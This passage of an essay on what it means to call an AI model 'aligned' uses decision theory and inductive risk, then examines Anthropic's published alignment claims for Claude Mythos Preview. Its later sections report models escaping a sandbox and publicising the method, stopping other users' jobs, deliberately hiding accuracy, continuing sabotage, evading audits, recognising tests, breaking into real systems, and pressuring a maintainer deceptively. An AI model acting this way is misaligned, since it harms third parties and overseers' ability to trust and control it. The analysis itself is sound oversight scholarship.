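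Levi thought that accepting a hypothesis is a gamble in which the inquirer weighs the value of an informative answer against the risk of a false one. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, sets out the rule from Levi's 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. The inquirer lists *k* possible answers, chooses a level of boldness *b* between 0 and 1, and rejects every answer whose probability is below *b*/*k*. If the two possible answers are that the payments model has the debt goal or the order-matching goal, an inquirer with a boldness of 1 accepts the debt goal once the probability of order matching falls below 50 percent. With a boldness of 0.1, the inquirer waits until that probability falls below 5 percent.

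A researcher might sensibly accept the debt goal at 51 percent to choose her next experiment, but the director shouldn't send the clerks home on that basis. Audi makes the same distinction with Rudner's drug, writing that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, and even take it himself if his life depended on it, but oppose its general use until there is more evidence.

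This is a good reply to Rudner's claim about scientists in general, but it is less useful to a vendor, because the vendor calls its model aligned so that customers will act on the description. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, similarly argues that scientists' false statements can do damage because many people treat what scientists say as authoritative, and that scientists are responsible for the damage they could have foreseen. On the license reading, "aligned" is already a claim about what people may rely on, so Rudner's fourth premise applies to it even if Levi is right about belief.

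### A threshold for reliance

Jeffrey illustrates his method for deciding when to act with someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the skater should go. The skater can't adjust the risk to his confidence, because he will either fall in or not.

Let *B* be the benefit of relying on a model that behaves, *L* the loss if it fails, and *p* the probability that it fails. If withholding reliance is worth zero, relying is better on average when

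(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), so the condition is

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The chance that the ice breaks is 1/5, which is below the skater's threshold of 1/2, so skating is worth the risk. If falling in were 999 times as bad as skating is good, the threshold would be 1/1,000, and he should stay on the bank.

For a benefit of 1, the thresholds are:

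| Loss if the model fails | Failure probability must be below | Clean trials needed for a 95 percent bound that low | Is a bound of 0.0003 low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 300 | Yes |
| 999 | 0.001 | 3,000 | Yes |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | No |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | about 3,000,000 | No |

The director's test therefore supports relying on a model when a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, but not on the same model with the same record when a failure would do a million times as much.

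Suppose the clerks' checks cost the firm $2,000 a week, or $5 for each of its 400 invoices. If the firm can't recover a wrong payment of $9,000, the threshold for the model's error rate is 5/9,000, or one in 1,800. The firm's draft license allows one wrong payment in 1,000. At that rate, the firm would lose an average of $9 on every $9,000 invoice to save $5. The license makes sense only for invoices up to $5,000, unless the firm demands a lower error rate. The test supports a rate of 0.0003, which is low enough for invoices up to about $16,700. For a payment of $3 million, the threshold would be one in 600,000, and the firm would need about 1.8 million trials without an error.

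### The cost of withholding reliance

The formula assumes that nothing goes wrong if the firm keeps its clerks, but clerks make mistakes too. If they let through a fraction *q* of wrong payments and their checks cost *c* per invoice, keeping them costs *c* + *qL* on average, where *L* is now the full amount of a wrong payment. Relying on the model costs *pL*, so relying is better when

*p* < *q* + *c*/*L*.

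If the clerks get one invoice in 2,000 wrong, the threshold for a $9,000 invoice rises from about 0.00056 to 0.00106, so one wrong payment in 1,000 becomes barely acceptable. A director who compares models with perfection will therefore turn down some that would have saved the firm money.

Wrongly refusing to rely on a model can also harm people outside the firm, such as a small supplier who waits weeks for a clerk to approve an invoice. Governments face the same problem. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* discusses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on too little evidence and waiting too long for more. But these harms have to be weighed at their actual size, and a vendor can't justify a risk of losing $3 million by saying that checking payments is tedious.

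### When nobody can defend a single probability

The formula takes a single value of *p*, which the director may not have. With a loss of 9,999 and a benefit of 1, the failure probability must be below one in 10,000 for her to rely on the model. After 10,000 clean trials, the uniform prior puts the chance of an error on the next invoice at one in 10,002, which is just low enough. The 95 percent upper bound is about three in 10,000, which is too high. She would therefore rely on the model if she used the uniform prior but not if she used the bound, and she can't determine from the record which to use.

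Levi allowed for this by letting an agent have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On his rule, as Seidenfeld explains it, an option is "E-admissible" if at least one probability in the set makes it the best option. Suppose the director can say only that the error rate is between 0 and 0.0003. If the threshold is 0.01, relying on the model is best throughout that range, so she doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the threshold is 0.000001, relying is best for error rates below it and withholding is best for rates above it. Both options are then E-admissible, so she needs another way to choose.

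She could pick the option whose worst expected result is least bad. For a benefit of 1 and a loss of a million, relying has an expected result of about −299 at the top of the range and withholding has a result of 0, so by this rule she should withhold. This is a milder version of the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule of minimizing the maximum risk. Jeffrey objected that following minimax everywhere means treating nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He thought extreme caution was sometimes right, but nobody had explained when. It seems reasonable when the firm could suffer a large loss that it could not recover from.

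### Losses that are permanent or fall on others

A firm can recover from a wrong payment if the bank refunds it. But if the model empties the account and the firm closes, the loss also includes everything the firm would have earned later. A firm with $3 million in the bank and a business worth another $20 million therefore has to enter a loss of about $23 million in the formula, which lowers the threshold to about one in 4.6 million.

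Permanent losses also make it worth waiting for information, even when reliance already passes the threshold. Suppose the director thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that will empty the $3 million account within the next five years. The expected loss is $30,000, and the firm would save $520,000 on checks, so reliance passes the threshold. If a one-month test would reveal the flaw, she should still run it first, because waiting costs about $8,700 in checks and avoids the $30,000 expected loss. If the bank would refund the money, she could start relying on the model at once and stop when the flaw appeared.

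The formula can also give the wrong answer when the person who decides doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose the firm pays invoices with its clients' money and is contractually liable for only the first $1,000 of a wrong payment. On a $9,000 invoice, the director's threshold is one in 200 if she counts only the firm's losses, and one in 1,800 if she also counts the clients'. Even then, the formula doesn't settle whether the firm may risk its clients' money to save $5 of its own. The clients could reasonably want a say even if the total benefit exceeded the total loss.

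Similarly, a vendor has a reason to accept weaker evidence than its customers should, because it earns a fee from each customer and may pay for few of their losses.

### Rat livers and borderline cases

Douglas argues that scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, as well as when they announce a result. The people who use the final number may never hear about those earlier choices, so Jeffrey's division of labor works less well than it would if the only risk came with the announcement. Douglas takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It means the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and she extends it to errors made at each of these stages.

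Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators used in setting limits for the chemical. The researchers gave rats different doses and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Pathologists evaluated the female rats' slides again in 1980 and 1990, and the tumor count was different each time. The seven experts who did the 1990 evaluation couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted.

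In a dioxin study, a pathologist who calls every borderline liver growth harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous protects the public better but may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because their bias would then affect every dose group about equally. It didn't work in this study, because the higher doses caused other visible liver damage that revealed the dose.

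Douglas holds that values can help scientists decide how much certainty to demand, but that wanting dioxin to be safe is no evidence that it is. She also accepts that the consequences of an error matter very little if there is almost no chance of making one, and that errors in some research have no effect outside it.

AI evaluation involves a similar step from data to verdict. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines how developers turn test scores into claims about risk and release in system cards, the documents they publish about their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on the validity of machine learning benchmarks, cites Douglas's article.

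### Choices inside an alignment evaluation

The firm's evaluation has its own borderline cases. The model might pay a second copy of an invoice but flag it for review, or pay a real debt to the right supplier three days early. Suppose 12 of the 10,000 test decisions are borderline and the rest are clearly correct. If the evaluator counts none of the 12 as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003 and the model passes. If she counts all of them, the bound is about 0.0019, nearly twice what the license allows, and the model fails.

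*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, acknowledges that judging behavior takes interpretation and that both human and AI judgments may be unreliable or biased. It checked its AI-based scores against human judges. This can show whether the AI applies the same standard as people, but not whether that standard is strict enough for a particular use. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats every evaluator as a fallible part of the system and states that its results depend on the chosen scenarios, values and thresholds.

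Someone also has to choose the scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* selects scenarios in which good behavior has a downside, such as disappointing a user. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, addresses whether an evaluation is informative about the risk in question. A suitable evaluation has to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance and be closely tied to the risk.

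Sample size matters for the same reason. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose. Douglas points out that it could not have detected one extra cancer per 100 rats, so a dose that looked harmless might not have been. A model that pays one in every 100 second copies would have about a 60 percent chance of passing a test with 50 of them. If the firm expects many second copies of large invoices, it should test far more than 50, even if those copies are a small share of its mail.

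Interpreting the rat study required an untested assumption about doses. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. According to Douglas, countries that made the first assumption allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that made the second, such as the United States. Evaluators make a comparable choice when they decide whether a model that has never failed with small payments should count as safe with large ones, and the harm a mistake could do gives them a reason to prefer the cautious assumption.

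The choice of pass mark trades the risk of approving a bad model against the risk of rejecting a good one. Suppose half the models on offer are good, with an error rate of one in 5,000, and half are bad, with an error rate of one in 500. The firm tests each model on 3,000 invoices, and rejecting a good one costs it $100,000. The last three columns show the average cost of wrong verdicts per model tested, each for a different cost of approving a bad model.

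| Failures allowed | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Bad approval costs $100,000 | Bad approval costs $1 million | Bad approval costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.2% | $23,000 | $24,000 | **$35,000** |
| 1 | 88% | 1.7% | $7,000 | **$15,000** | $92,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.2% | **$4,000** | $32,000 | $310,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 15% | $8,000 | $76,000 | $755,000 |

The firm should allow up to two failures if approving a bad model is as bad as rejecting a good one, one if it is ten times as bad, and none if it is 100 times as bad. Allowing none means rejecting nearly half of the good models. A longer test would make both errors less likely, but it would cost more. Douglas mentions that a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

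Evaluators sometimes take the pass mark from an earlier product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of inferring that an updated model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two versions that have been in use for more than a year. This keeps whatever balance of errors people accepted for the old versions. If those versions only drafted emails and the new one can send payments, the old pass mark is probably too low.

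Finally, the evaluator has to decide when to stop testing. A model that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the vendor runs a fresh set of 3,000 each time the model fails, and stops at the first clean set, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting one within ten attempts. Reporting only the clean set would be misleading, so the vendor should fix the stopping rule in advance or report every attempt. An evaluator can reasonably stop when further results would be unlikely to change the decision, or when further testing would cost more than a better decision is worth. Both judgments depend on how much harm an error would do.

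### Can truth depend on the stakes?

This may seem to make alignment depend on the wrong things. If the firm cancels its insurance, a wrong payment will cost it more, so it may need better evidence to keep using the model. But the cancellation doesn't affect whether the model will make a duplicate payment, and it would be absurd to say that it made the model misaligned.

One reply is to separate truth from acceptance, as Levi and Audi do. The stakes change how much evidence people should demand before relying on the claim that the model holds second copies, but not whether the claim is true. This seems right, but it leaves open what a vendor is doing when it accepts the claim on behalf of customers with different stakes.

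A fixed standard of acceptance won't solve that problem. Audi uses the lottery paradox to show why. If people accepted every hypothesis with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets they would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Similarly, if a model gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, the director can be 99.9 percent sure of each of the next 1,000 decisions, but the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63 percent. She can rely on the model for each payment without accepting that it will make no mistakes.

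Some philosophers instead think that knowledge depends on the stakes, a view known as pragmatic encroachment. Jason Stanley defends a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In a well-known example, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on depositing her paycheck this Saturday, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If a large bill is due and her account is nearly empty, she seems not to know it, although her memory is just as good. Similarly, the director might know that the model will hold a duplicate $9 invoice without knowing that it will hold a duplicate $9,000 invoice.

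Under pragmatic encroachment, the stakes affect whether a true belief counts as knowledge, but not whether it is true. This explains why "I know it will be fine" sounds reckless when a mistake would be disastrous. But it also implies that the firm could gain knowledge about its model by buying insurance, and that two directors with the same test results could differ in what they know because one is richer. Defenders can accept these results, though many people find them hard to believe.

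The license reading can instead account for the stakes in the license's terms, which already include a limit on invoice size and a maximum error rate. "No more than one wrong payment in 1,000, on invoices under $5,000" is a claim about the model's behavior, and canceling the firm's insurance doesn't make it false. The firm then needs a stricter license, which the old evidence may not support. Likewise, Jeffrey's doctor and vet would each get a license for their own use instead of sharing one verdict on the vaccine.

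This is the best of the three replies for the word "aligned". It keeps truth fixed, as Levi and Audi wanted, and the director can use it without a theory of knowledge. The evidence supports a claim about the error rate equally for everyone who has it, but how far it justifies relying on the model depends on what each person could lose or cause others to lose by doing so.

The vendor can't know what every customer has at stake, but it can publish the error rate and its upper bound and let each customer supply their own benefit and loss. Those figures still depend on choices the vendor has made, such as whether paying a second copy and flagging it counts as a failure. If the vendor publishes the 12 borderline decisions along with the bound of 0.0003, a cautious customer can count them as failures and use a bound of 0.0019 instead.

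## One published claim examined: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic made a claim much like the vendor's, but supported it in far more detail. It gave a small group of outside customers access to a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a system card that calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic has released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". The card adds that the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic has released. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published at the same time, gives the full reasoning and concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

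### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains how both statements can be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous parts. Similarly, a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. It often works in ways users find hard to follow, and they check it less because it usually does well.

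On the inner-fact reading, the two statements are about different things. "Best-aligned" means that the goals or values inside Mythos Preview are closer to the intended ones than those inside earlier models. Risk also depends on what the model can do and what people let it do, just as the danger of a climb depends on the height of the cliff as well as the guide's caution.

On the license reading, "best-aligned" means people can expect fewer bad actions from the model on a given task, and the risk goes up because they rely on it for more. Suppose the firm's old payments model gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong and may pay up to $1,000, so its errors cost at most $1 per invoice on average. A new model gets one in 5,000 wrong, and the finance director raises the limit to $50,000. The average loss can now reach $10 per invoice, although the new model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

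The two statements are therefore consistent on either reading. But the comparison holds only if someone who is careful on ordinary climbs is also careful on dangerous ones. That is a reasonable assumption about an experienced guide, who has usually done many hard climbs already, but for a new model it still needs evidence. "Best-aligned" also ranks the model only against Anthropic's own releases, and the best of those may not be good enough for a particular job.

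### What earlier versions did

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its staff used the model, nearly all with versions before the final one. In a separate test, a simulated user asked an earlier version to break out of a closed computer system and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. In a third, it got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method and then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate.

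Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to finish their assigned tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. Someone using the intentional stance would probably agree. "It wants to finish the task and cares too little about the rules" fits the escape better than "it wants to be free", since the model reported its escape to the researcher as instructed. But Anthropic also found that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active inside the model during its attempts at concealment. A model can apparently aim to deceive someone about one answer without a wider plan.

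Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests before giving its staff broad access to the model. Those tests missed the most concerning behavior, which emerged only when people used the model for real work. Anthropic then added training that penalized such behavior. It has not seen equally severe misbehavior in the final version, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

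### The argument from earlier models

The *Alignment Risk Update* is mainly about whether Mythos Preview would try to do something that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic argues partly from continuity with earlier models. It thinks Claude Opus 4.6 and the models before it were too bad at keeping secrets to hide a dangerous goal through a huge number of uses. If any of them had consistently pursued such a goal, warning signs would have appeared after its release. None appeared, so Anthropic infers that its way of developing models tends to produce ones without dangerous goals. Because it developed Mythos Preview in a similar way, it concludes that this model probably has none either.

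This resembles the argument from similar products that Littlewood and Strigini examined. Anthropic gives its version less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview is further ahead of Opus 4.6 in capability than earlier releases were of their predecessors. That gap weakens the argument because the new model may not be the same kind of product as the old ones and, if it had a dangerous goal, might be better at hiding it. Anthropic also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its training did not readily make them coherently or subtly misaligned. But these were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which is much less capable than Mythos Preview.

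### Tests and pilot use

The alignment tests were mostly encouraging. Behavior related to deception fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. Internal evidence suggested that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main test suite, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which could have affected the results. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

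Some results were less favorable. When an outside partner had an early version take over AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, the model actively continued the sabotage more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. In the most recent of four such exercises, the audit failed to catch the model, which misbehaved only in circumstances that didn't arise in the audit or in the company's current use of its models.

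The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for a danger that worried Anthropic and found that neither Mythos Preview nor another Claude model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI cautions that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so the result doesn't settle how they would behave outside a test.

Anthropic's main answer to this problem is pilot use, in which its own staff gave the model real work. Because this work isn't a test, the model can't be behaving well merely because it recognizes one. But Anthropic acknowledges that its staff's requests may be less varied and less hostile than those in its audits. Pilot use is therefore good evidence of how the model will behave on similar work, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in strange or extreme situations.

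### Three explanations for finding nothing

Apart from the recklessness, Anthropic found no tendency that would significantly raise the risk. It considers three explanations. The model may have no unknown dangerous tendencies. It may have some and have hidden them. Or it may have some that didn't appear often or clearly enough in the tests and pilot use for anyone to notice.

Anthropic gives no probabilities for these, but invented ones show how the inference works:

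| Explanation | Probability before the assessment | Chance of finding nothing | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unknown dangerous tendencies | 90% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Tendencies that the model hides | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Tendencies that appear only in unusual circumstances | 5% | 60% | 3.2% |

The 10 percent in the second row stands for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. In one test, researchers gave the model a password to keep secret, but it could not reliably do so through long conversations with an automated investigator. If a model with something to hide had a 50 percent chance of getting through the whole assessment, the probability in that row would fall only to 2.6 percent.

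A model able to hide a goal might also hide how good it is at hiding things, and Anthropic can't rule this out. It was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse on the password test than Opus 4.6, but thinks it unlikely that the model failed on purpose, partly because scores on other secret-keeping tests changed plausibly from one generation of models to the next, a pattern that would be hard to fake. This reply is sensible for now, but it depends on the model's lack of a skill, so it will get weaker as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

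The third explanation is the problem of novel cases again. Anthropic thinks pilot use reduces this risk considerably, because the work probably included opportunities for each kind of harm it was worried about. It expects the remaining risk to come from changes in how the company uses the model, such as new software around it that brings out behavior nobody has seen. Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the first explanation is correct.

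### A definition that fits both readings

The misalignment that worries Anthropic most is what it calls coherent misalignment, in which the assistant is "well described as consisting of a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent". Dennett could accept that wording, since it requires only that a description fit. But the definition also requires that computations Anthropic would consider misaligned play a causal role in most of the assistant's actions, which is a claim about what happens inside the model.

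A model could meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. If a model is a large collection of heuristics, as Belrose and Pope picture it, the whole might behave like one agent with a bad goal even though no single computation looked misaligned. Anthropic's definition doesn't settle whether to call such a model misaligned, but people who had to rely on the model would have good reason to treat it that way.

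Anthropic contrasts this with context-dependent misalignment, in which the assistant is better described as several agents, at least one of them misaligned, that emerge in different situations. It suggests roughly measuring coherence by the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computations, as judged by someone with perfect knowledge of the model's internals. In a footnote, Anthropic admits that even this person might struggle to say whether some reasoning was misaligned, because the answer may depend on how the reasoning generalizes to other cases. So the part of the definition about the model's internals may itself depend on predictions about its behavior.

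The measure also shares a weakness with Dennett's measure of patterns, because it counts every input equally. A misaligned response to one input in a billion would barely change the result, even if that input gave the model access to something irreplaceable. Anthropic expects narrow misalignment to be less dangerous on the whole, partly because its triggers may not coincide with the best opportunities to do harm. But Anthropic also thinks audits are less likely to find it.

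### The April claim as a license

The two documents contain an entry for every part of the license that the firm drew up for its payments model:

| Part | Entry for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Whose aims | Anthropic's, as it states them in its constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave |
| Tasks | Coding, data generation and other work inside Anthropic |
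| Conditions | Use similar to the pilot use, with the company's safeguards in place |
| Degree of reliance | Moderate confidence that the model would not attempt any of six kinds of harmful action |
| Defeaters | New training that could change the assessment; a new kind of internal use that brings out unseen behavior; signs of a hidden goal |
| Issuer | Anthropic |

The six kinds of action include planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and copying the model's weights to an outside computer. Anthropic excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. It also excludes use by outside customers because few had access. The license still covers reckless acts that break the constitution, even if the model doesn't intend the resulting harm. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that the model would cause one of the six harms this way, for example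 by bypassing a security rule and leaving a permanent gap.

In the system card, Anthropic separately urges outside customers not to use the model where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The phrase "best-aligned model" includes none of these limits, so anyone who repeats it alone implies a much wider license to rely on the model than Anthropic gave.

Anthropic also warns that its findings do "not trivially extend" to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of training. It expects to redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the result. This is the right policy, but it is in tension with the continuity argument, which extends findings from one model to the next. The two are compatible only if the record of earlier models counts as some evidence about a new model but is never sufficient on its own.

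Anthropic developed the model, assessed it and was probably its heaviest user. It therefore has better evidence than anyone else and bears some of the risk. But it also benefits from a favorable assessment, and many of the harms it considers would fall on other people. It removed some passages from the public version of the assessment and said some outside reviewers would see them.

### Up to 200 cases in 100 million

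The *Alignment Risk Update* includes one figure that looks like an error rate. When the model ignored instructions to get past an obstacle, it was usually open about it. Anthropic found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002 percent of completions. A completion is a single output from the model. The limit is two in a million, so

0.000002 × 100,000,000 = 200.

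A heavily used model could therefore be dishonest in this way 200 times in 100 million completions without exceeding the reported rate. If a long task takes 200 completions, the same rate allows dishonesty in as many as four tasks in 10,000.

The figure covers only the cases that Anthropic's automated review found. If the review found half of them, the limit would be four in a million. The figure also comes from the company's own use, and other users may give the model more reasons to cover something up. But the system card attributes the clear cases to earlier versions and reports none for the final one. By the rule of three, about 1.5 million independent completions without a case would support a limit of two in a million for that version.

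Whether 200 cases are acceptable depends on what the dishonesty is about. At a rate of two in a million, relying on a completion meets the threshold for reliance only if the harm from a dishonest one is less than about 500,000 times the benefit of an honest one. It would easily meet that threshold if the risk were a false remark about a trial run of some code, but it might not if the risk were a concealed change to the company's security system.

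Dishonesty was also much rarer than the attempts to get around restrictions that it sometimes concealed. Anthropic puts those attempts at less than 0.01 percent of completions, which could still mean nearly 10,000 in 100 million.

### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, objected to calling Mythos Preview even slightly "aligned." *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange that followed. Soares argues that the early incidents were warnings that unknown machinery inside the model was steering it toward something unintended. In his view, Anthropic trained the model until the warnings disappeared and then praised the result. He expects such machinery to steer a model roughly where people want while the model is weak, but somewhere quite different once the model is more intelligent.

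Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and helped draft the system card, replied that the card had been fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for a superintelligent system. He also disagreed in part with a disclaimer Soares had suggested, which said that nobody knows what is going on inside the model, that complex internals govern its behavior in ways people don't understand, and that modest changes in its options could plausibly change its behavior radically. Thomas put his agreement with these claims at about 50, 75 and 40 percent, respectively.

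The charge of superficial retraining is partly fair. Once a developer trains against a symptom, the absence of that symptom is weaker evidence that the cause has gone. But Anthropic designed the new training tasks to differ from its alignment tests, didn't adjust those tasks to improve the test results, and didn't copy the real situations in which the problems had appeared. If the model then behaved better in those situations, it had learned something more general than how to pass a particular test, though that doesn't show how far the improvement extends.

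Eliezer Yudkowsky, also a longtime critic of AI developers, compared the model to a brilliant candidate in imperial China who gets record marks for essays on Confucian ethics. A candidate with enough ability can predict what the examiner wants, so high marks are little evidence of the candidate's values. He thought Anthropic could truthfully have claimed only that the model had set new high scores on its alignment benchmarks. But pilot use is more than an exam, and it exposed the model's recklessness. Someone who wants only to license the candidate to write essays can also rely on the marks, though they are a poor guide for an emperor choosing a governor.

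If "aligned" describes a fact about what is inside the model, Soares and Thomas disagree about that fact, and neither has the evidence to settle it. Much of what Soares wants, though, is a clearer scope for "aligned" when the word is read as a license to predict and rely on the model. His remark about modest changes in the model's options is a warning about the limits of that license, and Anthropic could print it next to the word "aligned" without accepting his theory of what is happening inside the model. thezvi places himself closer to Soares's view than Thomas is, but finds Soares too demanding. He thinks Mythos Preview is, for now, about as aligned as Anthropic believes, but he is less sure of this than Anthropic is.

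### The breaches of July 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional systems, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real target.

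| Model | What it did | What it did when its target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

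Mythos Preview was not one of the three models, so the breaches don't show that the April license was wrong. The license also wouldn't have covered these tasks. It was for work inside the company with Anthropic's safeguards in place, whereas these were tests in an outside company's environment, without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic might also have counted some of the attacks as honest mistakes.

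Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had false information and pursued no goals of their own. That is a reasonable account of how the attacks began, but blaming a false belief can excuse almost any action, as with the payments model that overlooked a ledger entry. It is more useful to compare what the models did when they had the right belief. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company's system was real and carried on, although in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The false instruction explains why both models started, but it doesn't explain why only the research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

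The incidents revealed no hidden goals, so the narrow form of the continuity argument still holds. But the incidents are evidence against a broader inference that customers might have drawn from it, that a new Claude model will respect limits because earlier ones mostly did.

### AISI's findings in August

A few days later, AISI disclosed an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. In ten of 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the test allowed and targeted real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the activity to July 25–28 and describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

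According to Scientific American, AISI tested seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

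None of the 19 actions came from Mythos Preview, so this incident doesn't refute the April license either. It also doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary work, because the tasks were demanding hacking challenges. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but we can't tell how much worse it is than another model without knowing how many runs each had.

### Later models and later claims

Later system cards make the incidents more relevant to Mythos Preview than readers might guess from the models' names. The Opus 4.8 card still calls Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model and gives Opus 4.8 a similar profile on most alignment measures. The Mythos 5 card describes that model's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. So a model with scores not far from Mythos Preview's went on to attack real systems. Mythos Preview might not have done the same, but this shows that scores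 like these are weak evidence about how a model will behave in a hacking test with internet access, so they can't support extending the April license to such tests.

Others doubt that "aligned" describes current models even in everyday work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Anthropic also lists overclaimed research results among the common mistakes its staff expect from Mythos Preview. This behavior doesn't necessarily contradict the *Alignment Risk Update*, which is about much more serious harms. But a customer who took "best-aligned" to mean that the model's progress reports are accurate would be disappointed.

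A developer can also withhold a license to rely on a model without knowing the model's goals. If internal tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits people have set, the developer can hold back its release on that ground alone, because such a model doesn't qualify for the license whether it oversteps from ambition, carelessness or a misreading of its instructions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release for a different reason, mainly because of what attackers could do with its hacking skills.

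Google DeepMind concluded that two of its Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. In November, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman replied, writing for Redwood Research, that its safety reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control of the models. Their objection can be correct even if both models are perfectly safe, because it concerns whether Google DeepMind has the evidence to justify relying on them.
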